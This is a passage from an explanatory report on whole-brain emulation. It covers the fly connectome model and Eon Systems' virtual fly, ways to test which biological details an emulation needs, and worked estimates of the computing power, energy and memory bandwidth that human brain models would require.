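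Some of the model's errors have a likely cause. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which helps to drive MN9. In a living fly, the second neuron may be active all the time, so inhibiting it allows the third to fire. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in the fly but had no role in the model. When researchers blocked a gene in Usnea alone that neurons need to produce neuropeptides, the effect on the fly was the same as silencing Usnea. Neuropeptides therefore seem to matter in the fly as well as in the worm.

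Shiu and colleagues say their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and its precise timing may be wrong. It succeeds at finding which neurons take part in two short pathways from sense organ to muscle. The connectome came from one fly and the experiments used others, so the comparison tests only what flies have in common. The model has no learning or internal states, so it can't be used to test whether such simple neurons would be enough for memory, or for behaviour that depends on hunger or recent experience.

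### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this brain model controlling a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called it "a copy of a biological brain" and the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours, according to Futurism. (Shiu is also one of the five authors of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.)

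Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious and describes the work as an integration of existing models. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints. When the body touches food or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching taste or touch neurons in the brain model. It runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and uses it to control the body for the next 15 milliseconds. Most of these output neurons are among the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to the nerve cord that controls its legs.

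| Behaviour | What the connectome model supplied | What other software supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards | A signal for speed, from the neuron type oDN1 | Leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | A signal for direction, from DNa01 and DNa02 | The same walking controller |
| Cleaning the antennae | A signal to start, from antennal descending neurons | Leg movements, from a trained controller |
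| Feeding | Activity in MN9 | The conversion of that activity into movement |
| Seeing | Almost nothing that affected behaviour | Activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system |

Eon's team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it implies that the realistic leg movements in the video are not evidence about the brain model. The connectome contributed to what the fly did and when, within a narrow choice of behaviours. The company says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

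Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues published a preprint in response. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the work and other neuroscientists' comments on it. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was better than a random one, because the company had not published the details. Shiu partly agreed, telling the magazine that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

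The Transmitter says that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward. Eon itself mentions only controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. In either case, the criticism applies to the walking, because a trained controller can produce a good walk whatever brain is attached to it. It applies less to feeding, because shuffling the connections in the original model almost always stopped MN9 from responding to sugar. Eon could repeat that test with the body attached by running the virtual fly with many shuffled connectomes and counting how often it still found food, cleaned itself and ate. Eon does not report such a test in its statement.

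### The mouse

The data needed to repeat even the fly experiment in a mouse don't exist, although Wissner-Gross also wrote that, after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". A mouse's brain has more than 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest fully detailed map of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the fly model, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many. People have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. Projects now under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, which is only 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

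Shiu and colleagues could test their model because the fly's connectome contained the whole path from the taste neurons to the motor neurons of the mouth. A cube of mouse visual cortex contains no such path. Most of its inputs and outputs connect to cells outside the cube, so modellers have to invent the missing signals. In detailed models of mouse cortex, they have also had to infer much of the wiring with algorithms instead of reading it from a scan. The largest recordings also cover only about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the mouse brain. Mouse models can therefore show whether a piece of cortex responds realistically to given inputs, but not yet whether a whole simulated brain would behave like a mouse's.

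### Removing one ingredient at a time

It is hard to tell from these models which details an emulation can omit, because each model differs from its animal in many ways at once. The fly model omits neuropeptides, gap junctions, dendrites and spontaneous activity, and any of these omissions could cause an error. A more informative test would be to build the most detailed model possible of a small animal, remove one detail and check whether the model still matches the animal.

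Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a version of this that they call a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which features a faithful model needs, and only then try to emulate a mammal. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* discusses going further with the worm by mapping the molecules throughout its body and disturbing particular proteins to learn what they do.

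When the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions were removed from BAAIWorm, its pattern of activity broke down and the simulated worm crawled forward less well. This shows that the finished model relied on those parts, but not that every model must have them. The model's other values had been tuned with the parts in place, and any model is likely to get worse if it loses a part it was tuned to use. Retuning the reduced model would make the test fairer, but because of degeneracy, the retuned model might match the recordings while working differently from the animal.

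As with the lobster circuits, researchers can get around this by testing both versions under disturbances that neither was fitted to. They could silence a neuron, block a neuropeptide or change the temperature in a living animal, make the same change in both models, and see which one predicts the result. If the reduced model does as well across many such disturbances, the detail it omits probably isn't necessary for the behaviour tested. The tools for this exist for the worm, as researchers have bred a strain whose neurons they can activate with light while recording the rest. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed using such methods to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

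Removing ingredients one at a time could still miss some that matter. If gap junctions and neuropeptides can each keep a rhythm going, a model might still produce the rhythm after losing either one, but not after losing both. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) similarly warn that changes with small individual effects could have large effects in combination. They work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, and they assume it is feasible, but their advice on testing doesn't depend on that assumption.

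Linssen and Koene recommend many tests of an emulation's network and behaviour. The network tests would compare neurons' firing rates, the regularity of the gaps between spikes, the strength of correlations between neurons and the network's responses to stimuli. The behavioural tests would compare skills such as memory, planning and movement. The emulation should match the original person rather than score highly, so the emulation of a person with dyslexia should also have difficulty reading. Linssen and Koene also suggest running altered versions of the same model to see which choices affect the results. For example, too long a time step can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and this fault gradually disappears as the step gets shorter. They cite one study that used tests of visual acuity to compare a detailed model of the visual cortex with a simplified version.

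Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient, and say it is unclear what score should count as a pass. One possible threshold is the noise floor, which researchers could measure by testing the same worm repeatedly. The standard could be looser for a species-generic emulation, which would only have to resemble a typical worm as closely as other worms do.

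Testing whether an emulation captures one particular animal is harder. The fly results can't show this, and neither can a recording and connectome from a single zebrafish. Researchers would need both from each of at least two fish, ideally with different training, to check whether each model had the right fish's memories.

Results from small animals might also not carry over to mammals. The worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses and hardly uses spikes, so an ingredient that is essential in a worm might matter less in a mouse. Conversely, a feature that makes no difference to a fly's feeding reflex might be necessary for a mammal's long-term memory. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult, so a mammal model would depend on rules learned in smaller animals for inferring function from structure. Zebrafish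 are the best check on those rules, since they are vertebrates and their neurons communicate with spikes. But even in zebrafish, a method might fit the recordings and still find the wrong circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) approaches this problem with a simulated zebrafish, where researchers can compare the mechanism a method finds with the one that produced the activity.

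## How much computation each level of detail demands

Nobody knows yet how much detail an emulation needs, but it is possible to estimate what each level of detail would cost to run. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. To run in real time, a model needs:

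FLOPS = number of parts × updates per second × operations per update

Finer detail adds parts, usually makes the equations for each part longer, and tends to require more frequent updates, because the time step has to be short compared with the fastest process in the model. Suppose an ion channel's gate returns to rest with a time constant τ, so that its displacement from rest, x, follows dx/dt = −x/τ. At each step of length Δt, the simplest method multiplies x by (1 − Δt/τ). If Δt is longer than 2τ, that factor is below −1, and x changes sign and grows at every step instead of shrinking towards zero. Some gates respond within a fraction of a millisecond during a spike, so modellers often use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 updates per second.

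Dividing dendrites into shorter compartments can increase the computation faster than it increases the number of compartments. Halving their length doubles their number. With the simplest method, it also cuts the longest time step that keeps the simulation stable to a quarter, so the model needs eight times as much computation. Better methods solve the equations for neighbouring compartments together, which avoids the shorter step but takes more operations per update.

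### The roadmap's estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom made order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain at most of their levels, and call the numbers "quite debatable".

| Level | Parts | Updates per second | Operations per update | FLOPS | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 1 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
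| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 chemical variables | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 chemical variables | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 chemical variables | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 chemical variables | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
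| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The level 4 figure should probably be 10^19, the product of its three factors. The level 5 figure is less certain than it looks, because Sandberg and Bostrom list its 1,000 operations as the number needed per millisecond but multiply them by 10,000 steps per second. Using 1,000 operations per millisecond would give 10^21.

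Level 4 replaces level 3's links between groups of neurons with individual synapses, which are a hundred times as numerous. Level 5 has the same number of parts as level 4, because Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 10,000 synapses per neuron at level 4 and 10,000 compartments per neuron at level 5. It needs more computation because each update takes 100 times as many operations and happens ten times as often. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments as level 5, with 100 chemicals in each. The largest jump is to level 10, which has 10,000 times as many parts as level 9 and a time step a billion times shorter.

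Storage grows much more slowly than computation because it doesn't depend on the time step. Between levels 3 and 9, storage increases 20 million times, while computation increases a million billion times.

The figures for levels 6 to 8 are probably too high, because they are based on updating every chemical's concentration 10,000 times a second, and many concentrations change far more slowly. If 100 updates a second were enough, level 6 would need 10^23 FLOPS instead of 10^25.

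Zanichelli and colleagues cite the roadmap's ranges as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS, excluding simulations of single molecules, and 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits of storage. The upper storage figure appears to be an error in one of the roadmap's appendices, where the entry describes 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The same entry gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS by counting 1,200 operations per compartment per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations usually take that many per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPS.

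The appendix also collects other people's estimates, which differ mainly in what they count. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that individual proteins might be computing elements, which gave an estimate of 10^23. The physicist Jack Tuszynski counted the building blocks of microtubules, the tubes that stiffen cells, as bits that switch every nanosecond, and got 10^28.

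### A worked count

A count for specific models shows where the computation goes. The leaky integrate-and-fire model takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. For 86 billion neurons, that is:

8.6 × 10^10 × (4 to 40) × 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOPS

A Hodgkin–Huxley model with five compartments per neuron, at 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, needs:

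8.6 × 10^10 × 5 × 1,200 × 1,000 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOPS

Neither figure includes synapses, of which the brain has 10^14 to 10^15. A time-driven program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and the roadmap's ten operations per update, the synapses need:

(10^14 to 10^15) × 10,000 × 10 = 10^19 to 10^20 FLOPS

That is at least 20 times the computation the five-compartment neurons need and thousands of times what the integrate-and-fire neurons need. Synapses account for most of the computation because there are thousands of them for every neuron.

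Most of those updates are unnecessary. After a spike, the conductance of a simple synapse decays as g(t) = g₀e^(−t/τ), so a program can calculate its value at any later time without going through all the steps in between. Synapses on the same compartment with the same τ can also share one running total, because the sum of several such curves decays in the same way. An event-driven program therefore computes a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need:

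(10^14 to 10^15) × 1 × 10 = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS

The reduction in synaptic computation equals the number of time steps per second divided by the mean firing rate. At 10,000 steps per second, it is 10,000-fold for a mean rate of one spike per second and 2,500-fold for four.

| Neuron model | Neurons alone | With time-driven synapses | With event-driven synapses, 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|
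| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | 10^19 to 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^15 to 1.3 × 10^16 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley | 5 × 10^17 | 10^19 to 10^20 | 5 × 10^17 |

For the whole model, the event-driven method reduces computation more than 7,000-fold with integrate-and-fire neurons but only 20- to 190-fold with five-compartment ones. Hodgkin–Huxley voltages change continuously, so the program still has to update the neurons at every step, and once the synapses need little computation, the neurons account for nearly all of it. Gap junctions also need constant updating because current flows through them continuously. Zanichelli and colleagues add that tracking events also takes computation, which can offset much of the reduction in dense networks that fire a lot.

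The roadmap's level 5 figure is about 20,000 times higher than the 5 × 10^17 in the table. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments per neuron, which is 10,000 in the roadmap and five in the table. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations, but that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. At 1,000 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need 10^20 FLOPS. The total therefore depends more on how far modellers can simplify dendrites than on the exact number of neurons or synapses.

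Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body and its surroundings would add several hundred trillion FLOPS, mostly to generate realistic vision. They consider this a minuscule fraction of the total, which is true for most models in the table. It would be a noticeable addition to the least demanding model, which needs around 10^15 FLOPS.

### The 2025 report's two scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues made similar counts for two scenarios. The simpler uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and falls smoothly after each spike. The more complex uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and Tsodyks–Markram synapses, whose limited supply of neurotransmitter runs down with use and then recovers. Both assume 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 32-bit.

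*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about 10^19 FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain, and 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse brain. But a figure caption in the full report gives about 10^14 FLOPS for the mouse, at least 50 times less. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* also gives a low estimate, 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses, which comes to between 9 × 10^16 and 9 × 10^17 FLOPS for a human brain.

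The most likely explanation is that the higher figures are for time-driven synapses and the lower ones for event-driven synapses. The web summary's figures for synapse density and brain volume imply about 2 × 10^11 synapses in a mouse brain. Updating all of them every 0.1 milliseconds, at ten operations each, would take 2 × 10^16 FLOPS, close to the higher estimate. With event-driven synapses, a five-compartment neuron needs about 6 million operations a second, which is within Schons's range and close to the caption's 0.3 to 4 million.

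A fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. By the same arithmetic, even the five-compartment, time-driven simulation of its brain needs only about 6 × 10^12 FLOPS, well within the capacity of a single modern graphics processor (GPU).

Both scenarios leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term changes in synapses. Without long-term synaptic changes, the emulation could not form new memories, so it would fail the roadmap's test of whether it learns like a member of its species. Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude the computation needed to fit the model to data before it runs, which they say nobody can yet estimate reliably.

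Adding the missing features might not require much more arithmetic. A common rule for learning changes a synapse according to the order in which the two neurons it connects fire, so an event-driven program would have to update each synapse when either neuron fires. That roughly doubles the number of updates, bringing the total to perhaps 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 FLOPS at one spike per second. Updating 100 billion glia ten times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, would take only 10^15 FLOPS. But these estimates depend on the rules being simple. If neuromodulators spread in ways that matter within each micrometre of tissue, or if learning depends on the detailed chemistry inside synapses, the computation required could be closer to the roadmap's figure for level 6.

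### Matching a brain's abilities

People often cite a much lower figure, 10^15 FLOPS, as the computing power of the human brain. One source is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy. He asks how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thinks 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

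Carlsmith relies most on his "mechanistic method", which counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses in just enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance. He finds estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. A second method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the visual cortex, which recognises images, and scales up the machine's computation to the whole brain. He gives this less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how typical it is of the rest of the brain. A third method derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the laws of physics. He also looks briefly at how much information the brain's parts exchange.

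He is a philosopher by training, not a neuroscientist. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Emulating a brain is harder than matching its performance. A program that matched a person's skill at chess or translation by methods no brain uses would be only a simulation. The mechanistic method comes closer to emulation, but it can still leave out any detail that doesn't affect performance, even if that detail distinguishes one person from another.

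A perfect real-time emulation could do everything the original person could, so it must need at least as much computation as the minimum required to match that person's abilities. Carlsmith, however, estimates how much computation would be enough to match them, which may exceed the minimum, so his figure isn't a lower limit for emulation.

### Comparison with the largest machines

El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOPS. Clusters built for AI have higher peaks, partly because their makers quote peaks for 16-bit arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOPS for Colossus, xAI's 100,000-GPU cluster. AI companies have since built larger clusters, so Colossus is a conservative benchmark for 2026.

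| Model of a human brain | FLOPS | Compared with Colossus's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, event-driven | 1.3 × 10^15 to 1.3 × 10^16 | About 0.001 to 0.01 per cent |
| Five-compartment, event-driven | 5 × 10^17 | 0.5 per cent |
| Either model, time-driven | 10^19 to 10^20 | 10 to 100 per cent |
| Roadmap level 5 | 10^22 | 100 times |
| Roadmap level 6 | 10^25 | 100,000 times |
| Roadmap level 9 | 10^30 | 10 billion times |

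In theory, existing machines have enough arithmetic capacity for spiking models and for models with a few compartments per neuron, but not for models that represent chemistry throughout the brain as the roadmap describes.

Peak FLOPS is a poor guide to what a brain model can use, however. Much of a GPU's peak comes from circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, which suits artificial neural networks. Much of a spiking model's work consists of fetching a few scattered numbers for each spike, doing a little arithmetic and storing the results, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory can also determine the size of the machine. The least computationally demanding model in the table needs the arithmetic capacity of at most about 13 of Colossus's GPUs, but storing 10^15 synapses at four bytes each would fill nearly 14,000 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory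 each.

The numerical precision at which a machine's peak speed is measured matters too, because rounding can erase small changes in a neuron's voltage just as it can in a synapse's strength. Near a typical resting voltage of −65 millivolts, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.06 millivolts apart. With rounding to the nearest value and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron whose voltage was rising by 0.2 millivolts per millisecond would never reach its threshold. Programmers can avoid this by storing the difference from the resting voltage or by using 32-bit numbers, but 32-bit arithmetic lowers the machine's peak speed.

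Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer that gives a rough idea of the gap. The model had 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses. In the time it took to simulate one second, the machine could nominally have done about 7 × 10^16 operations. The time-driven count used above gives only about 1.3 × 10^15, or 2 per cent of that. Some of the difference is probably real work that the count misses, since each synapse had three variables to update. But if a human-scale model used only 2 per cent of Colossus's peak, Colossus could run the event-driven five-compartment version in real time, while the time-driven version would be at least five times too slow.

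## Whether the physics of logic circuits allows real-time speed

An operation count shows how much work a model involves, but not whether logic circuits can do that work in real time. Sceptics of emulation think the circuits can't, at least for any model detailed enough to be worth running, because a digital computer has to calculate what a brain's physics does with few resources.

### The case against digital hardware

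Charge builds up on a neuron's membrane as currents flow in, so the membrane adds the currents without doing any arithmetic. A whole living brain uses about 20 watts. A digital computer has to store the voltage as a string of bits, fetch it from memory, calculate the current through each kind of ion channel, add the results and write the new voltage back. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment needs 1,200 operations per millisecond, and each operation switches thousands of transistors.

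To support her claim that brains depend on their medium in practice, Chirimuuta cites a 1998 comparison by Rahul Sarpeshkar. He found that analogue circuits can in principle use much less energy and far fewer components than digital ones, but are more affected by noise. She also cites Rosa Cao's point that every neuron has a set of chemical sensors. There seems to be no efficient way to reproduce what these sensors do without the original chemistry.

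Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that all real information processing uses energy, and that the amount depends on the material doing the processing. Even if thinking is a kind of computation that could in principle run on anything, he argues, most materials might need too much energy or time to run it. An animal that processes information too slowly can't recognise a predator before it attacks. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about the output of a nuclear power plant.

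In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) quotes and disputes this claim. Krauss put the brain's consumption at 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. That is about 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

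### The case for digital hardware

Transistors are much faster than neurons. A 3-gigahertz processor completes about 3 million clock cycles in the time one spike lasts, so one circuit can simulate many neurons in turn. A five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron needs about 600 operations for each 0.1-millisecond step, so an arithmetic unit that does one operation per cycle could simulate 500 such neurons in real time. Builders can also add more units. Neurons work simultaneously and mostly affect their neighbours, so Sandberg and Bostrom consider brain models naturally suited to parallel computers.

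An emulation in a data centre can also draw more power than the brain's 20 watts. The brain's energy use is limited because an animal has to find food for it and because its only coolant is blood that is already at body temperature. Sandberg notes that the brain doesn't have enough energy to fire more than about 1 per cent of its neurons at the same time.

Sandberg reports an estimate that the brain uses 10^-14 joules per synaptic transmission. The El Capitan supercomputer draws about 30 megawatts at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOPS, or 17 picojoules (17 × 10^-12 joules) per operation. A simple synapse model that takes ten operations per transmission would therefore use 17,000 times as much energy on El Capitan as the brain does. Even so, if 10^15 synapses each receive one spike a second, the brain uses 10 watts on them and the computer would use 170 kilowatts, which is less than 1 per cent of El Capitan's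 power.

Sandberg replies that Krauss's result depends on how many operations Krauss assumed a brain performs. The world's computers then used an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. A good graphics processor of the time used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation, so the same number of operations a second would have needed 16 gigawatts.

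Sandberg also thought Krauss was too pessimistic, because the energy used per operation had been halving every 1.57 years rather than Krauss's three. Krauss's figure has held up better for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100, the chip in the original Colossus cluster, uses about 10 picojoules per 32-bit operation by its maker's ratings. That makes it only four times as efficient as the graphics processor Sandberg cites, which came out seven years earlier. The H100's circuits for multiplying blocks of 16-bit numbers use about 0.7 picojoules per operation, but brain models can seldom make full use of them.

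Sandberg mainly argues that an artificial intelligence wouldn't have to work as a brain does. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds, because the computer represents the items far more compactly. That is a good answer to Krauss, who was writing about AI in general, but it doesn't support the case for emulation, which has to reproduce what the neurons do.

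### The minimum energy of computation

Physics sets a minimum energy for any computation that discards information. A logic gate that computes AND, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, nobody can tell from it which of three possible inputs produced it. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases heat of at least:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and 3.0 × 10^-21 at body temperature. Twenty watts at body temperature therefore allows about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10^22, because he uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one.)

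A detailed model would quickly use up that allowance. Sandberg assumes 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which leaves about 8 million erasures per second for each synapse. Each synapse's Hodgkin–Huxley compartment would need 1.2 million operations a second, so each operation could erase only seven bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits. The sceptics are therefore right that, even with 16-bit numbers, no conventional digital computer at body temperature could run this model on 20 watts. But the minimum would be only about 46 watts, a trivial amount of power for a data centre.

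Estimates of how much computing a brain does based on the same limit depend almost entirely on what counts as an operation. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes up to 6.24 × 10^18 double-precision operations a second, each erasing 128 bits. That gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts it attributes to the brain's computing and communication. Sandberg starts from a study of simple model neurons, which lose about one bit of information per spike. For a whole brain, that is about 10^11 bits a second, which gives a minimum of 3 × 10^-10 watts. The two minimums differ by a factor of nearly ten billion.

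The limit is more useful for checking a specific model. This table compares the minimum power needed at room temperature, assuming each operation erases only one bit, with the power needed at El Capitan's efficiency.

| Model of a human brain | FLOPS | Landauer minimum at one erasure per operation | Power at 17 picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment, event-driven | 5 × 10^17 | 1.4 milliwatts | 9 megawatts |
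| Time-driven, highest estimate | 10^20 | 0.3 watts | 1.7 gigawatts |
| Roadmap level 5 | 10^22 | 29 watts | 170 gigawatts |
| Roadmap level 6 | 10^25 | 29 kilowatts | 170 terawatts |
| Roadmap level 9 | 10^30 | 2.9 gigawatts | 1.7 × 10^19 watts |

El Capitan operates on 64-bit numbers, so a more realistic minimum energy per operation would be at least 64 times higher. Even so, a machine running at 10^18 FLOPS is far from the limit, since El Capitan uses roughly 100 million times the minimum energy for each operation. According to *Scenarios and branch points*, switching one transistor takes about 10^-17 joules, only about 3,500 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The rest of the gap arises because each operation needs a great many switches and data has to travel along wires.

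Chirimuuta leaves open whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or physics itself. The table suggests that the answer depends on the level of detail. At level 6, which tracks the concentrations of chemicals, today's hardware would need eight or nine times all the power humanity uses. Updating the chemicals 100 times a second instead of 10,000 would reduce this to 1.7 terawatts, still about half of the world's electricity. The obstacle at level 6 is the efficiency of existing chips, which could in principle improve a great deal. Level 9 also tracks where protein complexes are in the cell. It would take 100 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun on today's hardware, and more than 180 gigawatts even at the limit, with 64 erasures per operation. If an emulation needed that much detail everywhere, the sceptics would be right about any ordinary digital machine.

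Reversible computing could in principle get below the limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information at each step to reconstruct its inputs, so it erases nothing. It can calculate a result, copy it and then run backwards to clear its working memory, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Sandberg points out that correcting errors still takes energy, unless the computer is extremely slow and cold. Reversible circuits also lose less heat the more slowly they switch, but a real-time emulation can't run much slower. Reversible circuits would matter for a model at level 9, but for the models at the top of the table, engineers could save far more energy by reducing losses unrelated to erasure.

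Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit either. Sandberg says that cryogenically cooled computers could do much better than the limit at body temperature. This is true of the computer alone, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and the minimum energy this takes exactly cancels the saving. There would be a gain only where the surroundings were already cold.

### The memory wall

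Arithmetic units can work only as fast as data reaches them. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that every two years, the peak speed of server hardware has grown 3-fold. Over the same interval, memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can read from memory) has grown only 1.6-fold, and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which chips can exchange data with one another) only 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, peak speed rose 60,000 times, memory bandwidth 100 times and interconnect bandwidth 30 times. Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has been even harder to improve.

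William Wulf and Sally McKee named this gap the "memory wall" in 1995. They reasoned that even if a small, fast memory on the chip already holds 80 per cent of the data a program needs, fetching the other 20 per cent will determine the program's speed once each fetch from main memory takes more than five clock cycles. Faster arithmetic would then make no difference.

How much slow memory reads limit a program's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. An H100 can do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. A synapse update that does ten operations on a 4-byte number has an intensity of 2.5, so it can use less than 1 per cent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

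Suppose that a human brain has 10^14 synapses, the low end of the range, and that a program stores 4 bytes for each. A time-driven run with steps of 0.1 milliseconds has to read:

10^14 × 4 × 10,000 = 4 × 10^18 bytes per second

An event-driven run, at an average of one spike per second, has to read:

10^14 × 4 × 1 = 4 × 10^14 bytes per second

The 100,000 chips of the original Colossus can together read about 3.4 × 10^17 bytes a second from their memories. The time-driven run would need 12 times that bandwidth, but only a tenth of the cluster's peak arithmetic speed. The event-driven run would need about 0.1 per cent of the available bandwidth, although storing the synapses would fill the memory of about 5,000 chips.

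Hodgkin–Huxley neurons still need updating at every step, so they can become the bottleneck instead. A five-compartment model of 86 billion neurons has 430 billion compartments, each with a voltage and three gate variables that together occupy 16 bytes. Reading and rewriting these values at every step would take 1.4 × 10^17 bytes per second, or 40 per cent of Colossus's total memory bandwidth, while the arithmetic would take only 0.5 per cent of its peak computing speed.

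Because axons are slow, a simulation can read main memory less often. If spikes from outside a group of neurons take at least a millisecond to reach it, a program can load the group into fast memory and advance it by ten steps before going on to the next, which cuts reads from main memory to a tenth.

Communication between chips may be harder to reduce. With 10^14 synapses, each neuron connects to about 1,200 others. If a program scattered the neurons at random over 5,000 chips, a typical spike would have to go to about 1,000 of them. At one spike per neuron per second and 8 bytes per message, each chip would receive about 140 gigabytes a second, nearly three times what the 400-gigabit network links common in such clusters can deliver. Real traffic should be far lower, because much of the brain's wiring is local and a sensible program would keep connected neurons together. Sandberg and Bostrom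 describe simulations that also saved time by combining all spikes sent from one processor to another into a single message.

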